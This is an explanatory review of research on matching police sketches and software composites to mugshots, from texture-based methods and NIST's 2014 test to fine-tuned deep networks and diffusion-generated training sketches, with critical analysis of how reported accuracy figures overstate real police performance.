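The composites in the PRIP-VSGC dataset often look very unlike the people they are meant to show. Galea and Farrugia suspect that one cause is the other-race effect, the tendency to recognise and remember faces of one's own race better than those of other races. An Asian operator made the composites, and most of the faces were Caucasian. They also blame the limitations of the Identi-Kit software.

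The e-PRIP dataset covers the same 123 people as PRIP-VSGC, but an Indian operator made its sketches with the FACES program. Both deep-learning systems that Galea and Farrugia compared scored lower on PRIP-VSGC than on e-PRIP. Changing the operator and the program together can therefore change a score considerably even when the faces stay the same, but this comparison doesn't show which change was responsible. The other-race effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Indian operator was also depicting mostly Caucasian faces. To separate the causes, several operators of different races would each have to use both programs.

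The researchers who built PRIP-VSGC had noticed that its composites were weaker likenesses than a second set, which another operator had made with different software. They relied mainly on the second set in their own experiments but did not release it. A low score on the public dataset may therefore be partly due to the poorer composites.

Galea tried to limit the other-race effect in the UoM-SGFS dataset. The operator was White, so he chose mostly White faces and included some people of other races to keep the set realistic. This makes the composites more consistent, but few of them show someone of a different race from the operator. Police cannot choose their cases this way, and the witness, the operator and the offender may all be of different races.

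## Tests on mugshot galleries before deep learning

Researchers with few sketches can still test on a large gallery by adding mugshots of thousands of unrelated people to the matching photographs and checking whether the software still finds the right face. Between 2011 and 2014, a Michigan State University laboratory led by the computer scientist Anil Jain ran several tests of this kind, and NIST ran one. The systems tested predate the spread of deep networks in face recognition, but the galleries were much closer in size to a police database than the few hundred photographs in most sketch datasets.

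### Matching by texture

In *Matching Forensic Sketches to Mug Shot Photos*, Klare, Li and Jain (2011) searched about 10,000 mugshots with 159 forensic sketches. Police Professional, in *New software will match sketches to mug shots on police database*, called the project the first large-scale experiment with sketches from real cases. Jain told the magazine that the software did not compare images pixel by pixel. Pixel comparison would work badly because an artist may draw a dark line where a photograph has only a soft shadow.

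Their method had four steps:

1. The software lines up the faces by the eyes and divides each image into small, overlapping square patches.
2. It describes the texture of each patch with two sets of numbers. The first, called SIFT, records how strongly the edges in the patch run in each of eight directions. The second, called local binary patterns, records whether pixels are lighter or darker than their neighbours.
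3. It combines these numbers into a shorter list, using weights learned from pairs of sketches and photographs.
4. It measures the distance between the sketch's list and each mugshot's list, and ranks the closest mugshot first.

Local binary patterns describe texture, which carries over from a photograph to a drawing better than brightness does. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and its eight neighbours, read clockwise, have values of 120, 110, 95, 80, 85, 90, 105 and 130. The software writes 1 for each neighbour at least as bright as the centre and 0 for each darker one, which gives 11000011. If the artist shades the whole area more heavily and every value falls by 30, the pattern stays the same. The software counts how often each pattern occurs in the patch, then repeats the count with neighbours further from the centre to pick up coarser texture.

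Many of these numbers still differ between a sketch and a photograph of the same person. The third step reduces their influence with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for combinations of numbers that separate people well. For a set of weights w, it maximises this ratio:

J(w) = (wᵀ S_b w) / (wᵀ S_w w)

S_b describes how much the numbers vary between different people, and S_w how much they vary between images of the same person. The ratio is high when a combination differs a lot from person to person but little between a person's photograph and their sketch.

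In a simplified example, two numbers describe each face. A man's photograph is at (2, 5), the sketch of him is at (2, 9), and a stranger's photograph is at (4, 8). The sketch is 4 units from the man's photograph but only about 2.2 from the stranger's, so the stranger ranks first. If the second number usually changes a lot in the training pairs when an artist draws a face, while the first hardly changes, the method gives most of the weight to the first. On that number alone, the sketch is 0 units from the man's photograph and 2 from the stranger's, so the man ranks first.

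The method used thousands of numbers per face but had few training pairs, so it could easily overfit. Klare and colleagues therefore split the numbers into groups and learned separate weights for each. The weights, like the correcting model that Ouyang and colleagues built later, can correct only differences that recur across many pairs, such as heavy pencil shading.

### The "45 per cent" figure

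Brendan Klare told Police Professional that with a database of more than 10,000 mugshots, "45 per cent of the time we had the correct person". He did not give the length of the candidate list in that sentence, so the figure does not necessarily mean that the software ranked the right person first for 45 per cent of police sketches. He also did not specify whether the figure covers all 159 sketches, or whether the researchers had first removed mugshots of people of a different race or sex, as they did in part of the study.

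The 45% reported in the press is very unlikely to be a first-place rate for all sketches. Five years later, Ouyang and colleagues also reached 45% with a gallery of about 10,000 mugshots, but they used 49 sketches classed as good quality and counted a match anywhere in the first 50 candidates. The press figure more likely came from a similarly long candidate list, probably combined with a filtered gallery or a selection of the better drawings. An officer would then have to look through dozens of faces, and even under these favourable conditions the right one would be missing more than half the time.

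### Comparing one feature at a time

A grid of patches works poorly when the sketch puts a feature in the wrong place. If a witness remembers the mouth correctly but the sketch shows it too low, the software may compare the drawn mouth with the chin in the photograph. *Matching Composite Sketches to Face Photos* (2013), by Hu Han and colleagues in the same laboratory, addressed this by comparing the parts of the face separately.

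The software marks the outlines of the features in both images. It cuts out each component, such as the eyes, nose or mouth, and describes its texture with local binary patterns. It then compares the matching components and combines the results into one score. A misplaced mouth can still resemble the right person's mouth, and one badly drawn component need not affect how well the others match. This especially suits composites, since many composite programs build a face from separately chosen features.

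Han and colleagues searched mugshot galleries with 123 composites and counted a success when the right photograph was among the first 100 candidates. With 10,123 mugshots in the gallery, their method succeeded for 77.2% of the composites (95 of 123), and a leading commercial system succeeded for 22.8% (28 of 123). With 1,316 mugshots, the rates were 89.4% and 52.0%, respectively.

The comparison shows that a method designed for composites could do far better than one designed for photographs when given the same images. It is weak evidence about police searches, because the operators who made these composites could see the photographs.

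### Forensic sketches and composites of the same people

Klum, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Sketch Based Face Recognition*, compared forensic sketches with software composites. They used one sketch and one composite of each of 75 people, so neither set had easier faces. Police seldom have both kinds of image for one suspect, so the researchers probably had the composites made for the experiment.

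The baseline was FaceVACS, a commercial photo-matching program from the German company Cognitec, tested on a gallery of about 10,000 mugshots. The right person was among the first 200 candidates for 4.1% of the forensic sketches (about three of 75) and 6.7% of the composites (about five of 75). A random selection of 200 mugshots would include the right person about 2% of the time, so the program did little better than chance on forensic sketches.

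Klare had told Police Professional that composite software tends to produce less accurate likenesses than a trained artist. The FaceVACS result slightly favors the software, but a difference of two people is too small to show which is more accurate.

The workload for police would have been large. The New York Police Department produced 273 sketches in 2012, according to *Sketch to Photo Matching* (Klum, Han and colleagues, 2014), a talk about the laboratory's work. If every offender had a mugshot in a gallery of 10,000 and the program found 4.1% of the offenders, the lists would include about 11 of the 273. Officers would have to look through 54,600 candidates to find those 11.

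### The FaceSketchID system

The laboratory then combined its two approaches in one program. *FaceSketchID System* (Klum, Klare and Jain, 2014) presented the program as ready for police to use. One part compares patches across the whole face, as Klare, Li and Jain had done, and the other compares facial components. The program adds the scores from both.

In the main test, Klum and colleagues used 265 forensic sketches, more than there are in any dataset other researchers can obtain. They mixed the matching photographs with 100,000 mugshots from the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida. They divided the sketches into five groups of about 53, trained the program on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group.

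FaceSketchID put the right person among the first 200 candidates for fewer than 20% of the sketches, even though everyone sketched was in the gallery. That was still many times better than the 0.2% expected by chance with a gallery of that size. FaceSketchID had an advantage over the three commercial systems in the study, because the researchers could train it on forensic sketches but could not retrain the commercial products.

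The researchers trained the program on 1,800 viewed sketches and tested it on 75 composites. The correct photograph was among the top 200 candidates for fewer than 30% of the composites.

When the true match ranked below 1,000th, Klum and colleagues found that the mugshots near the top of the list often looked more like the sketch than the right person did. The problem in those cases was the sketch rather than the program. In other cases, the right person and many strangers all resembled the sketch. Neither a better program nor a careful reviewer would help much with these failures, since both have only the sketch to go by.

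### Filtering by age, race and sex

Witnesses can usually give an offender's sex and rough age, even when they cannot describe a facial feature such as the nose. Demographic filtering uses this information to narrow the gallery before the search. Klum and colleagues removed every mugshot of a person whose sex or race differed from the description or whose age was outside the stated range. Race was recorded as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.

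The filter improves the right person's rank only by removing strangers who don't fit the description, and leaves the similarity scores unchanged. If 500 strangers score higher than the right person and 50 of them fit the description, the right person moves from 501st to 51st. Across the 265 forensic sketches, filtering roughly doubled the range of the results, but the program still found fewer than 40% of the people among the top 200 candidates.

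The talk gives two examples from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. A search with a courtroom sketch of Dzhokhar Tsarnaev ranked his photograph 88th before filtering and 2nd afterwards. A search with an image of his brother Tamerlan, drawn from surveillance footage, ranked the right photograph 2,113th before filtering and 20th afterwards. In both searches the filter removed about 99% of the other people who had ranked higher. Both artists could see their subject, in person or on footage, so neither image relied on a witness's memory.

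Four other examples show the rank of the right photograph after filtering, with the same gallery of 100,000 mugshots:

| Description | FaceSketchID | Commercial system 1 | Commercial system 2 | Commercial system 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, 20–30 | 1 | 330 | 221 | 5,482 |
| Hispanic woman, 25–35 | 75 | 238 | No rank | 365 |
| White man, 20–30 | 11 | 2,052 | No rank | 3,658 |
| Black man, 35–45 (active case) | 1,297 | 5,192 | No rank | 4,115 |

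None of the commercial systems ranked any of these four people in the first 200, even after filtering. FaceSketchID ranked three of them in the first 200. The presenters chose the examples, so these results can't be used to estimate a success rate. The example labelled as an active case had the worst result.

Filtering can also remove the offender from the search. If the witness thinks a man of 38 is about 30 and police search only for men aged 25 to 35, the filter excludes his mugshot before the program compares any faces. The same can happen with race if a witness describes a man as Hispanic and his arrest record lists him as white. If filtering raised the share of offenders found from 15% to 35% when the description was correct, but one description in five was wrong, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 35%, or 28%. That is still better than no filter, but the search would have no chance of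 success in a fifth of cases, and police would not know which ones. They could reduce this risk by also searching without the filter. A test that takes age, race and sex from the suspect's own records would not measure this risk.

Filtering makes the list shorter and easier to check, but the strangers who remain all fit the witness's description, so a reviewer can no longer reject any of them for being the wrong age, race or sex.

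### The NIST test of 2014

All of these studies came from one laboratory, which had designed the methods that did best. NIST, which had no product in the comparison, evaluated commercial search software in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Face Identification Algorithms* (Grother and Ngan, 2014). Most of the evaluation used photographs, but one test used sketches. For that test, NIST added the matching photographs to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots of other people and checked whether the right one was among the first 50 candidates the software returned.

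The best algorithm, from 3M Cogent, missed the right person in 73.3% of searches. The miss rate was 73.8% for NEC's algorithm, 78.5% for Toshiba's, 80.3% for Morpho's and 81.5% for Neurotechnology's. Grother and Ngan concluded that "sketch searches mostly fail". They described the results as a best case because an artist had drawn the sketches while looking at the photographs.

At first sight, these commercial systems did much better than FaceVACS had done a year earlier. The results for commercial software are easier to compare side by side:

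| Test | Images used to search | Mugshots in gallery | Candidates counted | Right person on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Viewed composites | 1,316 | 100 | 52.0% |
| Han and colleagues | Viewed composites | 10,123 | 100 | 22.8% |
| Klum and colleagues, 2013 | Composites | About 10,000 | 200 | 6.7% |
| Klum and colleagues, 2013 | Forensic sketches | About 10,000 | 200 | 4.1% |
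| Grother and Ngan, best algorithm | Viewed sketches | About 640,000 | 50 | 26.7% |

The best algorithm in the NIST test found the right person more than six times as often as the search with forensic sketches did, even though the NIST gallery was about 64 times as large and the list was a quarter as long, which should have made the search much harder. Better software may explain some of the difference, but the main reason is most likely that the NIST sketches contained no errors of memory or description.

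Photo searches were already far more reliable than sketch searches. American Security Today reported that in NIST's 2014 evaluation, they failed to find a matching photograph that was in the database 4% of the time. By 2018 the figure had fallen to 0.2%, and all the best algorithms used convolutional neural networks, a kind of deep network designed for images. The commercial systems in the sketch tests predated this change, so their scores are a poor guide to what current software can do with a sketch. The improvement in photo searches is also a poor guide, because it wasn't measured on drawings.

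NIST updated its 2014 evaluation in 2018 and again in 2019. The 2019 NIST report covers frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam pictures and photographs taken in uncontrolled settings, but no sketches. The 2014 results may therefore be the most recent official figures for sketch searches.

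## Deep networks retrained from photo recognition

Researchers had too few sketches to train a deep network from scratch, so they took one that already recognised photographs and fine-tuned it, training it further on the few sketches they had. The systems they built between 2015 and 2018 are now outdated because developers use much stronger photo networks. Sketch researchers still use fine-tuning, though, and the older experiments measured what each step adds.

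### Photographs first, then sketches

Mittal, Vatsa and Singh (2015), in *Composite sketch recognition via deep network*, were among the first to retrain a photo-trained network to match sketches. Their network learned a general representation of faces from about 30,000 photographs, and they then updated it with sketches and photographs of 48 people. They tested it on composites of the other 75 people in the e-PRIP and PRIP-VSGC datasets. According to Galea, the right person was among the first ten candidates for 60.2% of the e-PRIP composites and 52.0% of the PRIP-VSGC ones, but came first for only about 5% and 8%, or roughly four and six people.

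Galea criticises this network for having few layers and for ignoring how the parts of a face are arranged. A convolutional network uses that arrangement. It moves small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels has 25 weights and one constant, however large the image is. Later layers combine the responses into larger patterns, such as an eye or a jawline.

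Filters that suit photographs can respond differently to a drawing. Suppose that, at each pixel, a filter subtracts the left neighbour's brightness from the right neighbour's. In a photograph, the edge of a pale jaw against a dark background might have brightness values of 200, 200, 50 and 50, and the filter gives −150 at both middle pixels. In a pencil drawing, the same edge is a dark line on white paper, with values of 250, 250, 50, 250 and 250, and the filter gives −200, 0 and 200 at the middle three pixels. A later layer that learned to detect a jaw from the first pattern may miss it in the second. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that both patterns lead to similar embeddings.

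Saxena and Verbeek trained a convolutional network on about 500,000 photographs, then fine-tuned it on the same small number of sketched people. Galea reports that its rank-10 rate was 65.6% on e-PRIP but 51.5% on PRIP-VSGC, which was no better than the 2015 system. The more suitable network and far larger set of photographs improved matching for one operator's composites but not for the other's.

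### Fine-tuning VGG-Face

The best-documented system of the period is the one Galea and Farrugia built from VGG-Face in 2018. They chose this network because it already recognised faces in photographs, which a sketch matcher has to compare with sketches. VGG-Face was about 97–99% accurate on ordinary photographs but did poorly on composites.

Fine-tuning changes each weight in small steps. In its simplest form, the rule is:

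new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The gradient measures how fast the network's error rises as the weight increases, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Galea and Farrugia used a rate of 0.001 for the layers they kept, so that training would not erase what the network had learned about faces. They used a rate ten times as high for the final layer, which started from random weights. With a gradient of 2, one step changes a weight in the kept layers by 0.002 and a weight in the final layer by 0.02.

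In the first of two stages, the researchers trained the network to classify images as one of 450 people. Each person's sketch and photograph shared a label, which pushed the network towards features that appear in both. A classifier limited to those 450 people is no use for searching a police database, so the researchers then removed its final layer. The layer before it describes any face with 4,096 numbers. In the second stage, they added a new layer that condenses these to an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and trained only that layer.

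### More images from a 3D face model

Galea and Farrugia added to their 900 original images using a 3D morphable model, a statistical model of how the shape and colouring of faces vary. Software fits the model to a picture of a face, and the researchers can then change the fitted face and render it as a new picture.

They made 644 altered versions of each image:

- Twenty had random changes to one part of the face, with five versions each for the eyes, the nose, the mouth and the rest of the face.
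- The other 624 made the person look older or younger, more male or more female, taller or shorter, fatter or thinner, or several of these at once.

Each of the 450 people had 645 photographs and 645 sketches, including the originals, for a total of 580,500 images. The researchers set aside a fifth of the training images to tune the system's settings.

All the altered versions kept the original person's label, so the network had to treat a sketch with a fatter face and a photograph with a thinner one as the same person, as it would if a witness had misjudged the offender's build. But the altered versions are not independent drawings. If the operator gave someone the wrong kind of nose, most of that person's 645 sketches have a version of that nose.

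### Training with triplets

The new layer learned from three images at a time. One is the anchor, an image of some person. The positive is another image of the same person, and the negative is an image of someone else. The triplet loss measures how far the three are from the desired arrangement:

loss = max(0, m + d(a, p) − d(a, n))

- a, p and n are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative.
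- d is the squared distance between two embeddings.
- m is the margin, the amount by which the negative should be further away than the positive.

Galea and Farrugia set the margin m to 0.1. If the positive is at a distance of 0.50 from the anchor and the negative is at 0.55, the loss is 0.1 + 0.50 − 0.55 = 0.05. The negative is correctly further away, but by less than the margin. Training reduces the loss by moving the positive closer or the negative further away. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the weights.

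The three-photograph gallery from the cosine similarity example shows why the choice of negative matters. The sketch was at a squared distance of 0.4 from the right man, B, and 0.08 from a stranger, A. With A as the negative and a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.42, so training would change the embeddings a good deal. With the other stranger, C, at 0.8, the sum is −0.3 and the loss is zero. Most randomly chosen strangers are like C, so a network trained on them would learn little. Galea and Farrugia therefore picked negatives at random only from those that gave a loss above zero.

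Triplet loss depends only on the difference between two distances. That is enough to rank candidates correctly, but it can make a single threshold unreliable. One person's sketch might be at a distance of 0.5 from the right photograph and 0.6 from the nearest stranger's, while another person's might be at 0.1 and 0.2. Both triplets have zero loss. A system that accepted only distances below 0.3 would miss the right photograph in the first case and accept the stranger's in the second.

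### What each step added

Galea and Farrugia tested the network on composites of 150 people from UoM-SGFS who were not in the training set. They searched only with the original composites, not the altered ones. The gallery held photographs of 1,671 people, including those 150. The researchers repeated the procedure with five different splits of the dataset into training and test subjects.

To see which steps mattered, the researchers trained versions of the system with some parts left out. They report how this changed the number of people found and the equal error rate. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts pairs of different people as often as it wrongly rejects pairs of the same person.

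| Comparison | People found | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the altered images to the original pairs | 6–13% more | 33% lower |
| Adding the layer trained with triplet loss | About 10% more at most list lengths | 37% lower |
| The fine-tuned system against the original VGG-Face | 15–35% more | 55.9% lower |

Fine-tuning on the original pairs alone, even with random cropping and flipping, improved on VGG-Face but only equalled the best hand-designed method. The network outperformed the older methods only with the 3D model.

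Leaving out any one kind of alteration made the results worse. The drop was largest without the changes in weight and height, probably because these affect how round a face looks, which a sketch can easily get wrong. Changes in age mattered least. Galea and Farrugia point out that the operator could see how old each person looked, and they expect age to matter more when police have only an old photograph.

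The final system ranked the right person among the first 100 candidates for 93.47% of the quickly made composites and 97.5% of the retouched ones, or about 140 and 146 people out of 150. A list of 100 is realistic because, according to the researchers, police typically look through 50 to 150 candidates.

### Why 93% is not a police success rate

The best hand-designed method in this comparison combined the same two approaches as FaceSketchID, the Michigan State program. It found about 87% of the people at rank 100, and the new system, at 93%, missed half as many. But FaceSketchID found fewer than 20% of the people in its own test with forensic sketches, even with lists of 200 candidates. Much of the new system's 93% must therefore come from easier conditions rather than a better network.

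The gallery held 1,671 photographs instead of 100,000, and the operator made the composites with the photograph in view. The deliberate distortions in the composites still affected the results. HAOG, a method that had scored 100% on the CUFS drawings, was among the weaker ones here. But EFIT-V composites are in colour and look more like photographs than pencil drawings do. The researchers suggest this as one reason why even the original VGG-Face, which was trained on photographs, did reasonably well on longer candidate lists.

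The gallery may also have given the network a shortcut. The 150 right photographs all came from FERET, like the photographs used for fine-tuning, while the other 1,521 came from four different collections. If the network picked up differences in lighting or cameras between collections, it could have ranked many of the wrong photographs lower without comparing faces well. Galea and Farrugia do not report a test of this. Every method searched the same gallery, so a shortcut would affect the comparison between methods less than the scores.

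One operator made all the composites, so the network may have learned that person's habits. But without further training, it beat the 2015 network on both e-PRIP and PRIP-VSGC, whose composites were made by other operators with other software and were in grey instead of colour. It had evidently learned something that carries over to new composites, though these were also viewed composites.

*Forensic face photo-sketch recognition using a deep learning-based architecture* (Galea and Farrugia, 2017) describes an earlier version for hand-drawn sketches. This version also used several altered copies of the sketch at search time and combined the network with a hand-designed method. Compared with a leading earlier method, it cut the error rate by 80.7% on viewed sketches. The gain was smaller on real forensic sketches, where it lowered the average rank of the right photograph by 32.5%.

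These two percentages measure different things, and a lower average rank may not help an investigator. Suppose the right photographs for three sketches are at ranks 10, 200 and 990, which average 400. If only the last one moves up, to 600, the average falls by 32.5%, to 270. An officer who looks at the first 100 candidates would still find only one of the three.

Galea's thesis, which covers the same line of work, includes forensic sketches that looked more like the top-ranked strangers than like the right person. Klum and colleagues had run into the same problem when using hand-designed features.

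### Adding hair colour, sex and other attributes

Another response to the shortage of sketches is to give the network information that the drawing lacks. A pencil sketch doesn't show hair colour, for example, but a witness may remember it. Five researchers at West Virginia University tried this in two papers in 2018.

Kazemi, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute-Centered Loss for Soft-Biometrics Guided Face Sketch-Photo Recognition*, used hair, race, glasses and sex. Allowing for unknown values, there were six options for hair, five for race, three for glasses and two for sex, which makes 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. The system has two networks, one for photographs and one for sketches with their attributes. Each combination has its own centre, a point in the space of embeddings, and training does three things:

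1. It pulls each photograph and each sketch to within a set distance of the centre for its attributes.
2. It pulls a person's sketch and photograph together and pushes different people apart.
3. It keeps the centres apart, with a greater distance between combinations that disagree on more attributes.

A mistaken detail should therefore do less harm than it would with Klum and colleagues' demographic filter. The centres for a blond man with glasses and a blond man without them are close together, so a mistake about the glasses should lower the right man's rank without excluding him.

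In *Deep Sketch-Photo Face Recognition Assisted by Facial Attributes*, Iranmanesh, Kazemi and colleagues (2018) trained networks to match faces and predict 12 facial attributes from each image at the same time. For each matching pair in training, the researchers chose four wrong pairs, two with the same attributes and two with different ones, so the networks could not succeed by comparing attributes alone.

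Both teams also had too few training pairs, so they first trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, using an edge filter to turn each one into an artificial sketch. They then imitated errors of proportion by shifting 25 points on each face by random amounts and stretching the images, which is simpler than using a 3D model.

The rank-10 rates below come from the two small composite datasets, with 48 people for training and 75 for testing:

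| Method | e-PRIP | PRIP-VSGC |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features, 2014 | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Mittal and colleagues, 2015 | 60.2% | 52.0% |
| A later method by Peng and colleagues, without a deep network | Not reported | 70% |
| Kazemi and colleagues, without attributes | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| Kazemi and colleagues, with attributes | 73.2% | 72.6% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, without attributes | 69.1% | 67.6% |
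| Iranmanesh and colleagues, with attributes | 76.4% | 72.3% |

Attributes raised the scores by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points, or three to six people out of 75. In their text, Kazemi and colleagues give lower scores without attributes, 65.3% and 64.2%, which would make their gain about 8 points. On PRIP-VSGC, neither deep network beat the method by Peng and colleagues without the attributes, so the gain over earlier work on that dataset depends on how realistic the attributes were.

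### Whether the attributes inflate the results

Both papers describe the attributes as information from an eyewitness, but no witness took part in the tests. Kazemi and colleagues labelled the datasets by hand, while Iranmanesh and colleagues used MOON, a program that recognises facial attributes. The hair colour labels must have come from the photographs, since a grey composite doesn't show it.

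Labelling the attributes from clear photographs almost certainly makes the results too good. A person who labels a clear photograph will rarely mistake a man for a woman or black hair for blond, but a witness may have seen the offender at night or in a hat. If a witness is right about each of four attributes 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, all four will be right in only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases. The other third of searches would start with at least one wrong attribute.

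The labels also describe the same photograph that the system has to find. If a woman wore glasses and had dyed her hair when the researchers' picture was taken, the search includes both, but a police mugshot might be five years old and show neither. Automatic labelling adds another problem, because its mistakes can help find the right person. If MOON labels brown hair as black because the photograph is dark, the search includes black hair, and the matching network processes the same dark photograph.

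Neither paper measures the size of this effect. The researchers could have estimated it by changing some of the labels at random and repeating the search, which would also have shown whether nearby centres protect against a witness's mistakes. They later took networks trained on 1,968 pairs and tested them on sketches from other datasets, including the 100 that Ouyang's art students drew from descriptions. The attributes helped there too, but the labels still did not come from the people who had described the faces.

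The gains are best read as an upper limit on what attributes could add, and a real description might add less than 5 points. They still support collecting the information, because witnesses can easily report hair colour and sex, and the network can use both.

### Linking sketch and photo representations

A third approach leaves the photo network as it is and learns how its description of a sketch relates to its description of a photograph. *Face Sketch Matching via Coupled Deep Transform Learning* calls its version DeepTransformer. Apart from terms that keep the solution from collapsing to zero, one layer of it minimises:

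‖TₛXₛ − Zₛ‖² + ‖TₚXₚ − Zₚ‖² + μ‖Zₚ − MZₛ‖²

Xₛ and Xₚ are the features that an existing network extracts from the sketches and photographs. Tₛ and Tₚ are grids of weights that turn these features into new representations, Zₛ and Zₚ. M predicts a photograph's representation from the sketch's, and μ sets how much that prediction counts. The first two terms fit each representation to its own kind of image, and the last term links the two representations. If each representation were a single number and the photograph's were usually 1.5 times the sketch's, M would be about 1.5.

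Learning such a link takes far fewer examples than retraining every layer of a deep network. The researchers used 2,129 pairs, nearly all of them viewed sketches. They then tested the system on the CSA dataset's composites of 90 people, which were made from memory. The table shows the rank-10 rates for a gallery of 90 photographs, one of each person at about the same age as in the composite. The middle column gives the rates when a small neural network makes the decision without the link.

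| Source of the features | Direct comparison | Neural network | DeepTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 2.2% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| Light CNN, another photo network | 11.1% | 25.6% | 34.4% |
| L-CSSE, designed by some of the same researchers | 16.3% | 30.2% | 44.2% |

The link improved every set of features, by 2 to 14 points over the neural network alone. However, some of the figures are hard to believe. Ten names picked at random from 90 would include the right person 11% of the time, so VGG-Face should have found about ten people even if its features were worthless, but it found only two. That suggests a fault in the direct comparison or in the paper's description of it. Even with the link, VGG-Face was barely better than chance.

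The 44.2% is well above chance, but it means that only about 40 of 90 people were found, in a gallery far smaller than any police force's. A commercial program found 16.6%. Both rates are far below the 93% on UoM-SGFS, perhaps because the makers of these composites could no longer see the photograph, although the datasets also differ in software and in the people who used it.

The rate was 42.6% with photographs of the same people when younger and 36.0% when older. Both galleries had about ten photographs per person instead of one, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of age.

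Later designs usually learned the link between sketches and photographs inside a single deep network. *Face sketch recognition using deep learning* (Fan, 2020) used Siamese networks, which process the sketch and the photograph with the same weights. Sharing weights means fewer must be learned from scarce data, but the network cannot treat a pencil line differently from a shadow just because the line came from a sketch. Fan added modules that direct the comparison to the same regions of both images. *SPOT-Face* (2026) criticises an earlier Siamese design for relying on a loss that compares pairs of images, with no separate step to align the embeddings of sketches and photographs.

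### What replaced VGG-Face

Researchers now start from photo-recognition networks trained with newer methods, especially ArcFace and AdaFace. ArcFace gives each person in the training set a direction in embedding space. A photograph's embedding has to be closer in angle to its own person's direction than to anyone else's, by a set margin. This compares the photograph with everyone in the training set at once, whereas a triplet includes only one other person. AdaFace changes the margin based on image quality.

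The training sets have grown as well. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) used an ArcFace network trained on WebFace42M, which has about 42 million photographs, compared with 2.6 million for VGG-Face. These methods are still in use. *MYSTIQUE* (November 2026), a paper on transferring one person's face to another picture, measures likeness with ArcFace and checks the results with AdaFace.

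Better photo networks still need training on sketches. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, an ArcFace network in the 2024 face-reconstruction paper recognised 96.4% of same-person pairs in a standard set of everyday photographs. *CLIP4Sketch* reports that, at the same rate and before any training on sketches, AdaFace recognised 66.1% of the pairs in WildSketch, whose artists drew over the photographs, and 14.4% in TUFTS, whose sketches were made with composite software.

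## Generated images and vision-language models since 2024

Researchers have tried to get around the shortage of real sketches for training by training networks on software-generated sketches, turning sketches into photographic faces before searching, or using general models that handle both images and text. None of these studies reports a test on a set made up only of sketches from police cases, so their scores mostly measure how well software handles the differences between sketches and photographs.

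### Training on generated sketches

*CLIP4Sketch* generates its training sketches with a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict that noise. For a single brightness value:

noisy value = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot. If the original is 0.6, the noise is 0.5 and a is 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78. A network that correctly predicts the noise as 0.5 can recover the original 0.6. If it predicts 0.4, it gets 0.675 instead. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Many different pictures could result, so the model needs guidance about which one to make.

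CLIP4Sketch guides the model in four ways:

1. An embedding of the mugshot from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, describes the general content of the picture.
2. An AdaFace embedding of the same mugshot describes whose face it is.
3. A short text, such as "a hand drawn sketch of a person", sets the style.
4. An edge map, which marks where the brightness of the mugshot changes sharply, fixes the position and outline of each feature.

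A small added network converts the two embeddings into the form the diffusion model uses for text. The researchers trained only this network and the layers that take in its output, using real pairs from about 4,460 people. They report that neither embedding gave good results on its own.

They then generated eight sketches for each of 27,264 people, four in hand-drawn styles and four in the style of composite software, and fine-tuned AdaFace on these sketches and the mugshots. Real datasets rarely have several sketches of each person. But all eight sketches came from one photograph and followed the same edges. The network could learn from them that a pencil line and a shadow may both mark the edge of a jaw, but not that a witness may have remembered the jaw as too wide. The older 3D face model that Galea and Farrugia used did change the shapes of faces.

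To check that the generated sketches were realistic, the researchers used AdaFace to score how closely real and generated sketches matched their photographs. The two sets of scores had similar distributions. However, the real sketches came from collections also used to train the generator, and many were viewed sketches. The check is evidence that the generated sketches look like those in research datasets, but only weak evidence that they look like police sketches.

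### Most of the gain came from artistic drawings

The main test searched a gallery of 10,000 mugshots with sketches of 980 people. Fine-tuning raised the rank-1 rate from 72% to 85%. In an open-set version, with the threshold set for a 2% false positive identification rate, the share of people the system missed fell from 51% to 33%.

Training on generated sketches can lower accuracy. The researchers also fine-tuned AdaFace on two sets of sketches made with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The rank-1 rate fell to 59% with one set and 14% with the other, both worse than with no sketch training.

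The 85% mostly reflects artistic drawings, because 796 of the 980 people came from WildSketch, whose artists drew over the photographs. The system found about 833 people in total. If that included everyone from WildSketch, it found only about 37 of the other 184, so its success rate on the harder sketches could be as low as 20%.

The true accept rates for each dataset, at a false accept rate of 0.1%, are more informative:

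| Test images | People | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildSketch, artistic drawings | 796 | 66.1% | 85.9% |
| IIIT-D, described as forensic and semi-forensic | 72 | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| TUFTS, made with composite software | 112 | 14.4% | 20.8% |
| Pairs of ordinary photographs | Not reported | 94.1% | 35.1% |

The improvement on WildSketch is about 157 people, far too many to be chance. It is about seven people on TUFTS and two on IIIT-D, which sampling error could easily explain. The IIIT-D rate fell to 44.8% with a quarter of the generated data, reached 60.5% with three quarters, and was slightly lower with all of it. The researchers suggest that more generated data may not be enough for sketches that depart from a person's real proportions.

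### The loss of accuracy on photographs

The bottom row of the table shows that AdaFace recognised 94.1% of same-person photograph pairs before fine-tuning and 35.1% afterwards. Fine-tuning on a quarter of the generated data caused most of this drop, lowering the rate to 53.2%. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, which happens when the weight changes that help with a new task undo what the network had learned about the old one.

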